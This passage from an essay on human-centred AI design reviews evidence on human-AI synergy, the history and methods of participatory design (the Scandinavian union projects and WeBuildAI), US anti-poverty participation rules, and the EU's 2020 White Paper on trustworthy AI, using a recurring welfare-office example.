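Applying moral theory also requires judgement. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) finds that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology, and recommends drawing on several. This should help a team notice more values, but not rank them. Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave open who selects the stakeholders, how to tell whether they agree, and who decides when the team has done enough. Participatory design would give the people affected a share in those decisions.

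### Do people and AI do better together?

Human-centred design takes time and money, but its advocates often claim that it lets a person and an AI system together outperform either alone. Researchers call this *synergy*, and distinguish it from *augmentation*, where the pair only has to outperform the person. Augmentation is much easier to achieve. A poor chess player who copies every move from a good program achieves augmentation but not synergy, because the program would play just as well alone.

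Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested the claim in a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Human–AI combinations did better than people alone, with a pooled effect of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two partners alone, with an effect of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures these experiments used, relying on the stronger partner alone would have been better on average.

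The effect was −0.27 when participants had to decide between fixed options and +0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but the gain for creating was not significantly different from zero, as it rested on only 34 effect sizes.

Which partner was better alone mattered even more. Pairs showed synergy when the person was better (+0.46) and a loss when the AI was better (−0.54). Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, included in the meta-analysis, illustrate both results. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

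Most of that evidence came from older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built an automated meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, in which AI agents find and read the papers and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the meta-analysis's findings as of October 2026.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
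| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also test the AI alone |
| Pair compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The overall pattern held when the technology changed. The shortfall looks larger, but the confidence intervals overlap, and excluding the outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20. AI alone did better than people at deciding, but the two were about equal at creating.

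The results on how to organise the work did change. In 2024, neither explanations from the AI nor a division of labour made a significant difference. In 2026, explanations were associated with more augmentation, and dividing up the work was associated with more augmentation and synergy. These comparisons are exploratory, and studies that divide up the work may differ from others in many ways. The AI agents may also have made undetected mistakes, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

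The 2026 meta-analysis is also limited to peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to appear, so many of them probably used models well behind the current ones. I don't expect newer models to make the claim true. If the 2024 pattern holds, they will outperform people on more tasks, and synergy will become rarer.

### When a second opinion helps

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, explain why synergy is so hard to achieve. They classify each decision by whether the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right. Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final decision follows them. Then only the disagreements matter, and two conditions follow:

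- The pair beats the AI if the person corrects more of the AI's mistakes than they wrongly override its right answers.
- The pair beats the person if the AI's advice corrects more of the person's mistakes than it introduces.

Suppose a caseworker and the welfare tool each assess the same 100 claims. Both are right on 74, only the tool is right on 16, only the caseworker is right on 6, and both are wrong on 4. The tool alone scores 90 and the caseworker alone scores 80. If she always knew which answer to trust, they would score 96 together. But she accepts the tool's answer in 13 of the 16 cases where only it is right, and keeps her own in 2 of the 6 where only she is right, so together they score 89. That is nine more than she scores alone but one fewer than the tool scores alone, because she corrects two of its mistakes and adds three.

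As the tool improves, she has fewer of its mistakes to correct and more chances to override a right answer with a wrong one. In their seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also describe a "dominance trap", in which people can become less likely to correct an AI that performs much better than they do. But they found that synergy is still possible with some automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, as long as the person and the AI make different mistakes.

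An AI is more helpful to the person working with it if it is less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were all right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, each increase of 0.1 was associated with a gain of about two percentage points in the human-AI pair's accuracy relative to its better member.

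People may also need a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When people received AI explanations without this feedback, the effect on synergy was −0.31. When they received both, it was +0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result.

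If feedback does help, the right to contest also has a practical benefit, because caseworkers can learn from objections where the tool goes wrong. But people rarely object when the tool wrongly approves their claims, so the feedback is lopsided.

### The organisation around the tool

Whether a caseworker can correct the tool also depends on her employer. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that companies have to keep "the organization in the loop" as well as the human. He bases this on two cases of predictive maintenance, in which software warns that a machine may soon fail.

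The first case was a German car manufacturer's chassis division. Early tests produced many false warnings, and an operator had to inspect the machine after each one. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system, partly because they feared that operators would change the thresholds to save themselves work. Operators worried that these key users would know too little about the individual machines. At a pump manufacturer, by contrast, technicians and data analysts worked out together why the AI had flagged an unusual reading. They then added what they learned to a rule-based program that staff could understand more easily.

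Herrmann concludes that staff need time to consider the AI's explanations and to know that colleagues and supervisors will support them when they challenge the AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives related advice for research, including deciding which partner is more competent at each task and when to collect the partners' independent judgements before they communicate.

So in the welfare office, the power to overturn the tool is worth little if a caseworker has six minutes for each objection, or if her manager holds every reversal against her. The city could add requirements on both points and test them, but there is little evidence that such measures work. Herrmann's study of the car manufacturer drew on four in-depth interviews, and he acknowledges that his organisational patterns lack empirical support. He did not measure whether companies that follow them get better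 results.

### Better results and respect for people

Human-centred design could be valuable because it leads to better results, or because it treats people with respect. The experiments address only the first reason, and only in part. They compare a person and an AI working together with each working alone, rather than a carefully designed tool with a carelessly designed one. They also don't measure what the warehouse worker gains from a letter that tells him the real reason he was refused.

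These findings do undermine one popular argument, that a person should take part in every decision because the pair will be more accurate. If the caseworker and the tool together decide 89% of claims correctly and the tool alone decides 90% correctly, her involvement adds 500 wrong decisions a year in a city with 50,000 annual claims. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that outperforming the person alone can be the right standard for the pair where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Those reasons, rather than a gain in accuracy, then have to justify her involvement.

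The argument from respect doesn't depend on accuracy in the same way. Even a claimant whom the city rightly refuses has an interest in knowing why and being able to respond. Officials would wrong him by throwing away his objection unread, even if reading it would have changed nothing, and no experiment on accuracy could refute this. But experiments can show how much accuracy is lost by respecting claimants in this way. Some of those 500 wrong decisions would leave people without money that the city owes them, which also fails to respect them.

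Respect is therefore a stronger argument for giving claimants real reasons and a right to contest decisions than for involving a caseworker in every decision. The city could let the tool make the first decision and have caseworkers concentrate on objections, where claimants can give them information the tool didn't have. This would also fit the tentative 2026 finding in favour of dividing up the work. Someone who thinks a machine should never refuse a person help, however accurate it is, might prefer a tool that can only approve claims and passes the rest to a caseworker. The city would have to ask claimants which arrangement they find more respectful.

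## What participation in AI design consists of

A city that asks claimants how its welfare tool should treat them has consulted them, but officials can still ignore their answers. *Participatory design* goes further by giving users or affected people a share in decisions about the system. The idea comes from Scandinavian trade unions, which in the 1970s wanted workers to have a say over the computers that employers were bringing into factories and offices.

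### The Scandinavian union projects

In 1970, the annual meeting of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union called for research into computers at work. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes the resulting project as the first major one in Norway that a union ran without employers. The project lasted from 1971 to 1973 and produced textbooks, training programmes and agreements on new technology, according to *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994). Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. The Swedish one, DEMOS, assumed that workers and employers had a basic conflict of interest that discussion could not resolve, so its researchers designed a procedure for negotiating over computers.

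Bjerknes and Bratteteig cite three reasons for user participation that two Scandinavian researchers set out in 1977. Workers know things about the job that designers don't. People who take part have more realistic expectations and resist change less. Members of an organisation also have a right to share in decisions that are likely to affect their work. An employer who cares only about output could accept the first two reasons, but the third would hold even if participation didn't improve the system.

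The unions also learned from the early projects that bargaining was not enough when vendors offered only products that workers disliked. So in 1981 the Nordic graphic workers' unions started UTOPIA, a project to design their own tools for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. Formal system descriptions were too abstract for the workers to criticise. *Co-operative Design*, a 2000 retrospective by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, describes how the team instead used wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus. The workers acted out making up a page with these props, and could point out what was missing without explaining their craft in words.

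A Swedish vendor built a pilot system from the resulting specification, and the newspaper Aftonbladet tried the image-processing part in production. Then the vendor ran short of money, and the full product never reached the market. Bødker and colleagues, who had worked on UTOPIA, value its methods and what the union members learned more than the pilot. They also admit that the work did not become much more rewarding at the time. Production later changed in the direction the unions had suggested, but by then the unions were weaker and top management supported the change, so it is hard to know how much the project contributed.

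UTOPIA also left some workers out. Newspapers employed typists, mostly women, to key in the journalists' text, and the new technology could have let these typists take over some of the graphic workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little sign of this in the work agreements that UTOPIA approved, and concluded that the project had supported one trade at the expense of women and unskilled men. Florence, their own project with Norwegian nurses, also involved doctors and nursing assistants, and the hospital kept using its pilot system after the project ended. But they also criticise Florence for concentrating on one profession and assuming more harmony among the staff than there was.

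### Who, when, about what, and with what power

The word "participation" covers both a printer redesigning a page-layout system and a shopper filling in a survey about a chatbot. We can tell such cases apart by asking who takes part, at which stage, on which questions, and with what power over the result.

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) draw a similar framework from nine traditions of research on design and democracy. They ask why a project needs participation, who is involved, what is open to their input and what form participation takes. For each question, they place a project in one of four modes, according to how much people can decide. The welfare examples below are invented.

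| Mode | What people do | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences | Claimants rank three draft refusal letters |
| Include | Discuss options that others have set | A claimants' panel debates whether the tool or a caseworker should decide first |
| Collaborate | Help create the options | Claimants and engineers draft several appeals procedures, and officials choose one |
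| Own | Decide the outcome and how to reach it | A claimants' council decides whether the city should use a tool at all, and runs the process itself |

The same project can belong in different rows for different questions. Claimants might have the final word on the letter but no say in the income threshold that triggers it. Timing also matters because early decisions limit later ones. Claimants who join after the city has signed the contract can improve the letter, but they are too late to suggest spending the money on ten more caseworkers.

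Delgado and colleagues sensibly do not claim that every project should aim for ownership. Most claimants probably don't want to spend their free time choosing a database, and a council of claimants would still have to answer to the taxpayers who fund the benefits. But an organiser who only consults participants should describe the process as consultation.

### What 80 projects let people decide

Delgado and colleagues applied their framework to 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. They also interviewed 12 people who had written some of them.

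| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Involved people in designing the user interface | 80 |
| Had its leaders identify and choose the participants | 74 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Took input on the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
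| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

Participants mostly influenced how a system looked and the explanations it provided. Only one project in ten let them influence the system's purpose. No project involved them early on in discussing how their participation would work.

The zero in the last row reflects less badly on the field than it seems to. Delgado and colleagues searched for papers about designing AI systems, so if a group of tenants had considered an algorithm for allocating flats and turned it down, their project would probably not be in the sample. The search also covered computing conferences and missed reports from charities and policy institutes. But if anything, the sample should make the field look better than it is, since these teams took participation seriously enough to write about it.

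The interviews help explain the pattern. Researchers in companies had to fit participation to senior management's targets. One interviewee in industry described the result: "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Academics had to publish quickly and find money for relationships that take years to build.

Many teams saved time by using what Delgado and colleagues call *proxies for participation*, meaning people or software that take the place of those affected. They found three kinds:

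- **Human stand-ins.** Teachers play the part of children, actors play patients, or a company asks employees who share a background with the target group. The stand-in may be wrong about the others, and even a real member of a group can't speak for all of it.
- **Go-betweens.** Specialists in user experience talk to the participants and report back to the engineers. They may amplify some voices and lose others. An interviewee on the technical side complained of hardly ever getting to talk to the participants.
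- **Algorithmic proxies.** Participants train a model to predict what they would choose, and the model then votes for them. People change their minds, so the model can go stale. In one project, many participants had different priorities by the end of the training from those they started with.

A proxy can still be better than the designer's own guess. A primary school teacher, for example, knows a good deal about what seven-year-olds do with a robot. But a team that has consulted a teacher may stop trying to involve the children themselves.

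### WeBuildAI: a food charity's algorithm

The best-documented use of algorithmic proxies is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a year-long project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens call the charity when they have food that will soon expire. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer delivers it. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so 20 per cent of the organisations got 70 per cent of the donations.

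The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but its staff weren't sure how to balance need against distance. Donors tend to be in richer areas, so sending food to poorer ones would mean longer drives for volunteers. Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one, and paid them $10 an hour. The group included three staff members, six volunteers, eight people from recipient organisations and six from donors.

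*Building a model of each person.* The researchers used earlier interviews to choose eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area, and the number of weeks since the organisation's last donation. Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two possible recipients should get the food. The software estimated the weights, β, that best explained that person's answers. It gave recipient *x* a score μ(*x*) = β · *x*, which is the sum of the factors after each is multiplied by its weight.

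For example, suppose all factors run from 0 to 1, and a volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time, 3 for poverty and 1 for time since the last donation. A nearby pantry has values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so it scores −0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.0. A more distant pantry in a poorer area has values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, so it scores −1.2 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7. The volunteer's model therefore ranks the distant pantry higher. With a staff member's weights of −4, 1 and 3, the nearby pantry would score 1.0 and the distant one −0.1, so the nearby pantry would rank higher.

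People aren't perfectly consistent, so the method treats each answer as a noisy comparison of two scores. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the WeBuildAI researchers, models the noise on each score as normal with variance ½. The difference between two scores then has variance 1, and the chance of choosing the higher-scoring recipient is Φ(*d*), where *d* is the gap between the scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 0.7, the volunteer would choose the distant pantry about 76 per cent of the time.

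*Checking the model.* Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules by hand. They then answered 50 new questions, saw where the two models disagreed with each other or with their answers, and chose one without knowing which was which. Ten chose the trained model and five their own rules. The trained models matched between 56 and 94 per cent of the participants' new answers. The participant with the 56 per cent match, which is little better than chance, chose the handwritten rules. Another man chose his own rules even though they matched only 76 per cent of his answers and the trained model matched 90 per cent, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

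How the researchers asked also affected what people seemed to value. One staff member gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, and more to travel time when she compared two recipients. She called the rules more idealistic and chose the model based on her comparisons. So a participant may not have "real" values that are independent of how researchers ask about them.

*Combining the models.* For each donation, every model ranks the eligible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings into a single list. All but one of the participants whom Lee and colleagues asked thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. Because there were only three staff members, each had about 15 per cent of the vote, compared with 3 per cent for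 each person from a recipient organisation. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and how each group ranked them, then makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations from 2018.

| | Dispatchers' choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
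| Inequality (Gini index, where 0 is perfectly equal and 100 is the maximum) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm reduced inequality without extra driving, which is a good result, but it was compared with busy people choosing recipients by phone. Choosing recipients at random, within the same limits on opening hours and food types, gave a Gini index of 32, which is more equal than the algorithm's result. Much of the gain in equality could therefore come from no longer favouring whoever came to mind first. To measure what participation added, Lee and colleagues would have needed a second algorithm, written by engineers who had consulted nobody. The simulation also couldn't show whether a pantry would have accepted the food or a volunteer would have agreed to the trip.

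Through the process, the staff learned that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. They also learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than the staff had assumed, probably because the volunteers they heard from were the ones who complained. Many participants came to trust the charity more, but one volunteer trusted it less because the staff's models gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her.

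412 Food Rescue now uses a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Lee. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves the others up the list if they are close by or haven't received anything for a while. It leaves out data on food insecurity because the figures are patchy across the areas the platform serves. The description doesn't mention participants' models or votes.

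Distance and time since the last donation are the two factors that the staff weighted most heavily in 2019. The measures of need that the volunteer cared about are missing. This could have happened without anyone overruling her, and patchy data is a reasonable excuse for leaving them out. But no one had promised the participants that their power over the prototype would extend to the product.

### "Maximum feasible participation"

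The United States once tried to guarantee participation by law. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, the centrepiece of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, paid for local "community action" programmes such as job training, legal aid and nursery classes, and required the "maximum feasible participation" of the people those programmes served. Congress didn't define the phrase, which could mean that poor people should hold some of the jobs, sit on the boards, or run the programmes.

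Local groups and city governments read it differently. In Syracuse, New York, a federally funded training centre helped public-housing tenants organise against the city's own agencies. The mayor objected, and the federal government stopped funding the centre directly. Other mayors complained that the federal government was paying people to fight them. Where cities held elections for representatives of the poor, hardly anyone voted, with turnout below 3 per cent in Philadelphia and below 1 per cent in Los Angeles.

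Congress then made the requirement more precise but weaker. In 1966 it reserved a third of the seats on local boards for representatives of the poor. In 1967 it reserved another third for public officials and gave local governments the option to take over the programmes. Few cities did, perhaps because the threat of a takeover was enough. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped plan the War on Poverty, argued in his 1969 book *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding* that the government had never known what it meant by "maximum feasible participation".

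He was right about the drafting, but the programmes were not a complete failure. About a thousand community action agencies still exist, and their boards must include representatives of people on low incomes. Parents still help to govern Head Start, the preschool programme that began under the Act. Participation lasted longest where the rules gave people specific seats and powers.

The best-known scale of participation dates from the same period. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on federal urban programmes, published a "ladder" that rises from manipulation, through consultation, to citizen control. Delgado and colleagues draw on it for their four modes. Arnstein argued that unless power changes hands, taking part is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" (quoted in McKee, 2023, *Human Participants in AI Research*).

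A city that promises claimants "meaningful involvement" in its welfare tool repeats the mistake of the US Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, which called for "maximum feasible participation" without defining it. The city would do better to promise that claimants will hold four of the twelve seats on the panel that approves changes to the tool, and that the panel can block those changes. Low turnout in elections for those seats is a harder problem. People who have just lost their jobs may not want to vote for a representative on an algorithm panel, and the few who do vote may not be typical of claimants.

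### Unpaid work and token consultation

Participation takes time, and the developer usually keeps the product. McKee examined papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. About 9 per cent of them involved collecting new data from people, and only a quarter of those reported paying them. The true share is probably higher, since a team may pay people without reporting it, and McKee used a language model to classify the papers. Most of these people were research subjects or data labellers who had no say in the design. Part of the complaint is that a company can call its lowest-paid work democratic if labelling images counts as participation.

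Researchers can pay participants, as Lee and colleagues did, or give them something they can use. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in Danish high schools where students label the sentiment of sentences in Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales. The project pools the labels from different classes, trains language models on them, and makes the models available to the classes that contributed. The students learn about both literature and AI. But the project took months of work with teachers, in a school system that rarely has time to spare, and the teacher community has not yet grown beyond the pilot school.

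Paying participants doesn't rule out token consultation, because an organisation can pay a panel generously for advice that nobody intends to follow. Elmqvist and colleagues summarise several earlier critiques, including a warning by Sloane and colleagues about "participation washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to improve its image. They also cite a review by Corbett and colleagues, who placed recent work on participatory AI on Arnstein's ladder and found that most of it informs or consults people without sharing control with them.

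Some of Delgado's interviewees replied that a little participation is better than none. This is often true, since two hours with claimants might be enough to discover that nobody understands the refusal letter. Delgado and colleagues point out that a little participation can also be worse than none, if it wastes people's time or gives an organisation an excuse to refuse them a real share in the decision later. I think whether it helps or harms depends mostly on what the organiser promises. Testing a letter with claimants for two hours is useful, but the city misrepresents that work if it cites it as proof that claimants approved the tool.

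Not every decision needs participation. Lee and colleagues accept that a closed process can be appropriate when everyone agrees on the measure of success, for instance if the only aim were to shorten volunteers' drives. Few welfare decisions have a measure of success that everyone agrees on.

### When AI is taken for granted

Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that participatory projects usually start too late, after someone has decided that the answer is AI. Gautam calls the belief that AI is inevitable "AI realism". People who take part under this assumption help improve a system they might have rejected, and their help makes it look legitimate. Gautam wants projects to develop options without AI alongside those that use it, to question efficiency as the main measure of success, and to show participants, before they decide whether to adopt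 a system, how much human labour it needs.

This seems right for the welfare office. If the real problem is a backlog, claimants should be able to compare the tool with a shorter form or more staff. It is less convincing as a general rule. A hospital that already uses AI to read scans still has good reasons to ask patients and radiologists how to run it, even if nobody will reconsider the purchase this year.

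Elmqvist and colleagues mostly share Gautam's aim. In "future alternatives", one of their five principles, they reject the idea that communities simply have to adapt to AI. But they limit their framework largely to systems built on existing general-purpose models, because no community project could afford to train one. This is realistic, but it means participants start from a product whose basic data and behaviour a company has already chosen. Their five case studies had to involve AI or algorithmic automation to qualify, so, like the 80 projects, they can't show how often people would say no to such systems.

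### Participants who don't represent those affected

The choice of participants can reverse what an AI system recommends. *Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (McGregor, 2022) describes a simulation of forest fires in which the software recommended putting out every fire when it optimised for home owners, who want clean air, and letting every fire burn when it optimised for naturalists. A team that invited only one of these groups could run the participatory process correctly and still get an extreme policy.

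WeBuildAI had a milder version of this problem. The researchers recruited volunteers from the charity's email list, and all but one of the participants were white. No one who eats the donated food took part, because the charity had no contact details for these people and they usually didn't know how the food reached them. Pantry staff spoke for them instead, and the researchers turned the staff's views into algorithmic stand-ins. Lee and colleagues planned to include the people who eat the food in later work.

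One defence of imperfect participation is that a developer who consults nobody is also acting as a stand-in, and usually knows less than pantry staff do. This supports using such participation as a source of information, but gives much less support to claims that "the community" has decided something.

Organisers can also recruit better by going to people who don't answer emails, paying for childcare, or selecting a panel by lot. Elmqvist and colleagues put some of their hope in lasting organisations. The graphic designers and musicians in one of their case studies thought that unions and professional associations would have to keep up the pressure, because individuals depend on the goodwill of the companies that own the tools. A union can hire its own experts and continue its work after a research grant runs out. But the typists at the newspapers also faced opposition from a union, and people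 who claim benefits for three months between jobs seldom have a union to represent them.

### Whether participation changes the system

Recent work gives many examples of participants influencing AI design but rarely measures that influence. One case in *Participatory AI* is Wikinsert, a browser extension that highlights sentences in a Wikipedia article where a given concept might be relevant. The team could have chosen automation early on, but after discussions with Wikipedia editors it built a tool that only gives hints and leaves every edit to people. This choice affects what the system does, not just how it looks. However, the preliminary evaluation involved five editors, all of whom already worked on AI for Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation's strategy also favoured tools that help editors over tools that replace them, so the team might have made the same choice without the discussions.

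Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their cases as analytical rather than empirical in purpose. There is also little new evidence on WeBuildAI. In a 2026 lecture, Procaccia still relied on the 2019 test with past donations.

Participants' influence is clearest when the system would not exist without them. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a project by Nekoto and colleagues (2020), who built machine translation for more than 30 African languages with contributors who often had no formal training in the field. They also produced new datasets and benchmarks. The project is evidence that participation can work outside small workshops. However, speakers of a language mostly agree that they want good translations, whereas claimants, taxpayers and caseworkers agree less about what they want from a welfare tool.

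A convincing test would give two teams the same brief and budget, let affected people share decisions in only one of them, and compare the systems a year later. This would be expensive, and a single pair of teams would prove little. A cheaper option would be for a city to publish the full specification of the welfare tool before its claimants' panel first meets, and afterwards list everything the panel asked for, what the city changed, and why it refused the rest. The public could then see whether the panel's requests had led to substantial changes or only trivial ones.

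## How the 2020 White Paper frames trustworthy AI

In February 2020 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, setting out what a law on AI might contain. The White Paper was a consultation document and had no legal force, but much of its plan became law four years later in the AI Act. The Commission called its approach "human-centric" and tied it to *trustworthy* AI, an idea it took from a group of experts it had appointed in 2018.

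### The expert group's seven requirements

The experts presented their guidelines in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. Under the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it has to meet seven requirements to count as trustworthy:

- **Human agency and oversight.** People can make informed decisions and keep proper oversight of the system.
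- **Technical robustness and safety.** The system is secure, accurate and reliable, and there is a fallback plan if it fails.
- **Privacy and data governance.** Data are of good quality, and only people with a legitimate reason can see them.
- **Transparency.** People know when they are dealing with AI and can get an explanation suited to them.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible and involve stakeholders throughout.
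- **Societal and environmental well-being.** AI benefits all human beings, including future generations, and developers take account of other living things.
- **Accountability.** Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

Most of these requirements protect people who use a system or are affected by its decisions. The sixth also covers people who will never have any contact with the system, including those not yet born. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that reports on media law, summarises it as treating society and the environment as stakeholders throughout a system's life. This is difficult because designers cannot consult either one directly in a workshop.

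The experts' account of "human-centric" is similarly split between the common good and individual rights. *Human-centricity in AI governance* (Sigfrids and colleagues, 2023) quotes two passages from it. Near the beginning, the experts want AI to work "in the service of humanity and the common good", while their glossary defines human-centric AI as an approach that puts human values at the centre "by ensuring respect for fundamental rights". The glossary entry also mentions the natural environment and future generations, but it relies mainly on rights. Rights protect a person against certain kinds of treatment, but a common good, such as clean air or a working court system, can get worse even when nobody has violated anyone's rights.

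In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Commission welcomed all seven requirements and linked trustworthiness to the EU's founding values. These include dignity and freedom, as well as democracy and the rule of law, which people can only enjoy together. The requirements were still voluntary, and the White Paper was the Commission's first attempt to work out which of them companies should have to meet.

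### Trust as a condition for uptake

The Commission wanted the White Paper to promote the use of AI and address its risks, and it proposed an "ecosystem" for each objective. The *ecosystem of excellence* consists of investment and support. Europe invested about €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia, and the Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year over the next decade. It proposed testing centres, master's programmes, help for small companies and an "Adopt AI" programme for public purchasers. It also called it "essential" that hospitals, public administrations and transport services start using AI quickly.

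The *ecosystem of trust* is a set of legal rules. According to the Commission, citizens fear being powerless against algorithmic decisions, companies worry about legal uncertainty, and a lack of trust is one of the main things limiting the use of AI. Clear rules would make AI more trustworthy, which would increase people's trust in it and lead more of them to use it.

This argument depends on trust and trustworthiness rising together. *Trustworthiness* means the properties that justify relying on a system, while *trust* is the attitude of relying on it. A bank might win its customers' trust in a poor credit-scoring system through advertising, and patients might refuse a hospital's excellent diagnostic system because of a scandal elsewhere. Uptake depends on trust, so making a system more trustworthy is only one way to increase uptake, and often not the cheapest.

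The Commission cited no evidence that mistrust was a main obstacle to the uptake of AI. Chatbots came into wide public use in the months after November 2022, before the EU had an AI law, so that kind of uptake didn't require binding rules. Such rules may matter more for a hospital or a city, which has to justify its purchases and may hesitate when it doesn't know who is liable for mistakes.

Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020), in their *Submission to the European Commission* on behalf of the AI Now Institute, object to treating regulation as "merely instrumental" to the wider use of AI. They think rules should help a society decide which uses are worth pursuing, and that nobody should presume an AI system is needed or beneficial until someone has shown that it is. The Commission did call the ecosystem of trust "a policy objective in itself", but it justified this objective by saying that it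 should give citizens the confidence to take up AI and companies the certainty to innovate. The disagreement matters in practice when a rule protects people but slows adoption, which is a reason to drop the rule if its purpose is to promote adoption.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data, had a related worry. The Commission had described AI in healthcare and transport as mature enough for large-scale use, without citing any evidence. The EDPS (2020) warned that this risked "blind uptake". It counted 531 studies published since 2013 on AI for processing medical images, but only 45 on pathological analysis and 10 on managing diseases. The number of studies is a crude measure of maturity, but the differences show that "healthcare" is too broad a category to judge as a whole.

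### Two tests for high risk

The Commission didn't want to burden every company that uses AI, so it proposed new duties only for *high-risk* applications. An application would normally have to meet two tests:

1. It is used in a sector where significant risks are likely. The law would list these sectors exhaustively. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security.
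2. The particular use is itself likely to create significant risks, for instance because it has legal effects on someone, could injure them, or has effects they cannot reasonably avoid.

There were two exceptions. AI used for recruitment, or for decisions that affect workers' rights, would count as high-risk in every sector. So would AI used for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a public place, and for other intrusive surveillance. The table applies these rules to a few systems, including the Commission's own hospital example.

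| System | Sector test | Use test | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that schedules hospital appointments | Met | Not met, since a fault would rarely do serious harm | No |
| The city's welfare tool | Met, if the law lists social security | Met, since refusing a claim has legal effects | Yes |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
| An algorithm that assigns pupils to schools | Unclear, since the Commission didn't mention education | Probably met | Only if the law lists the sector |
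| A doorbell camera that recognises faces | Probably not met | Arguable | Only if it falls under the second exception |

The doorbell camera is a borderline case of remote biometric identification, which the Commission defined as establishing the identities of several people at a distance, continuously and in a public space, by checking them against a database. A camera that compares everyone on the pavement with a householder's stored list of familiar faces nearly fits this definition, but the Commission was probably thinking of the police rather than householders.

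Both sets of critics thought the tests too narrow. The EDPS wanted the sector to be a reason to assess a system, not a condition for regulating it. It also called the scheme "all or nothing", because a system just below the threshold would face no new requirements. EU data protection law, by contrast, gives some duties to everyone who processes personal data and more to those who create high risks. The EDPS wanted a few basic safeguards for every AI system, such as documentation and openness about the system's goals.

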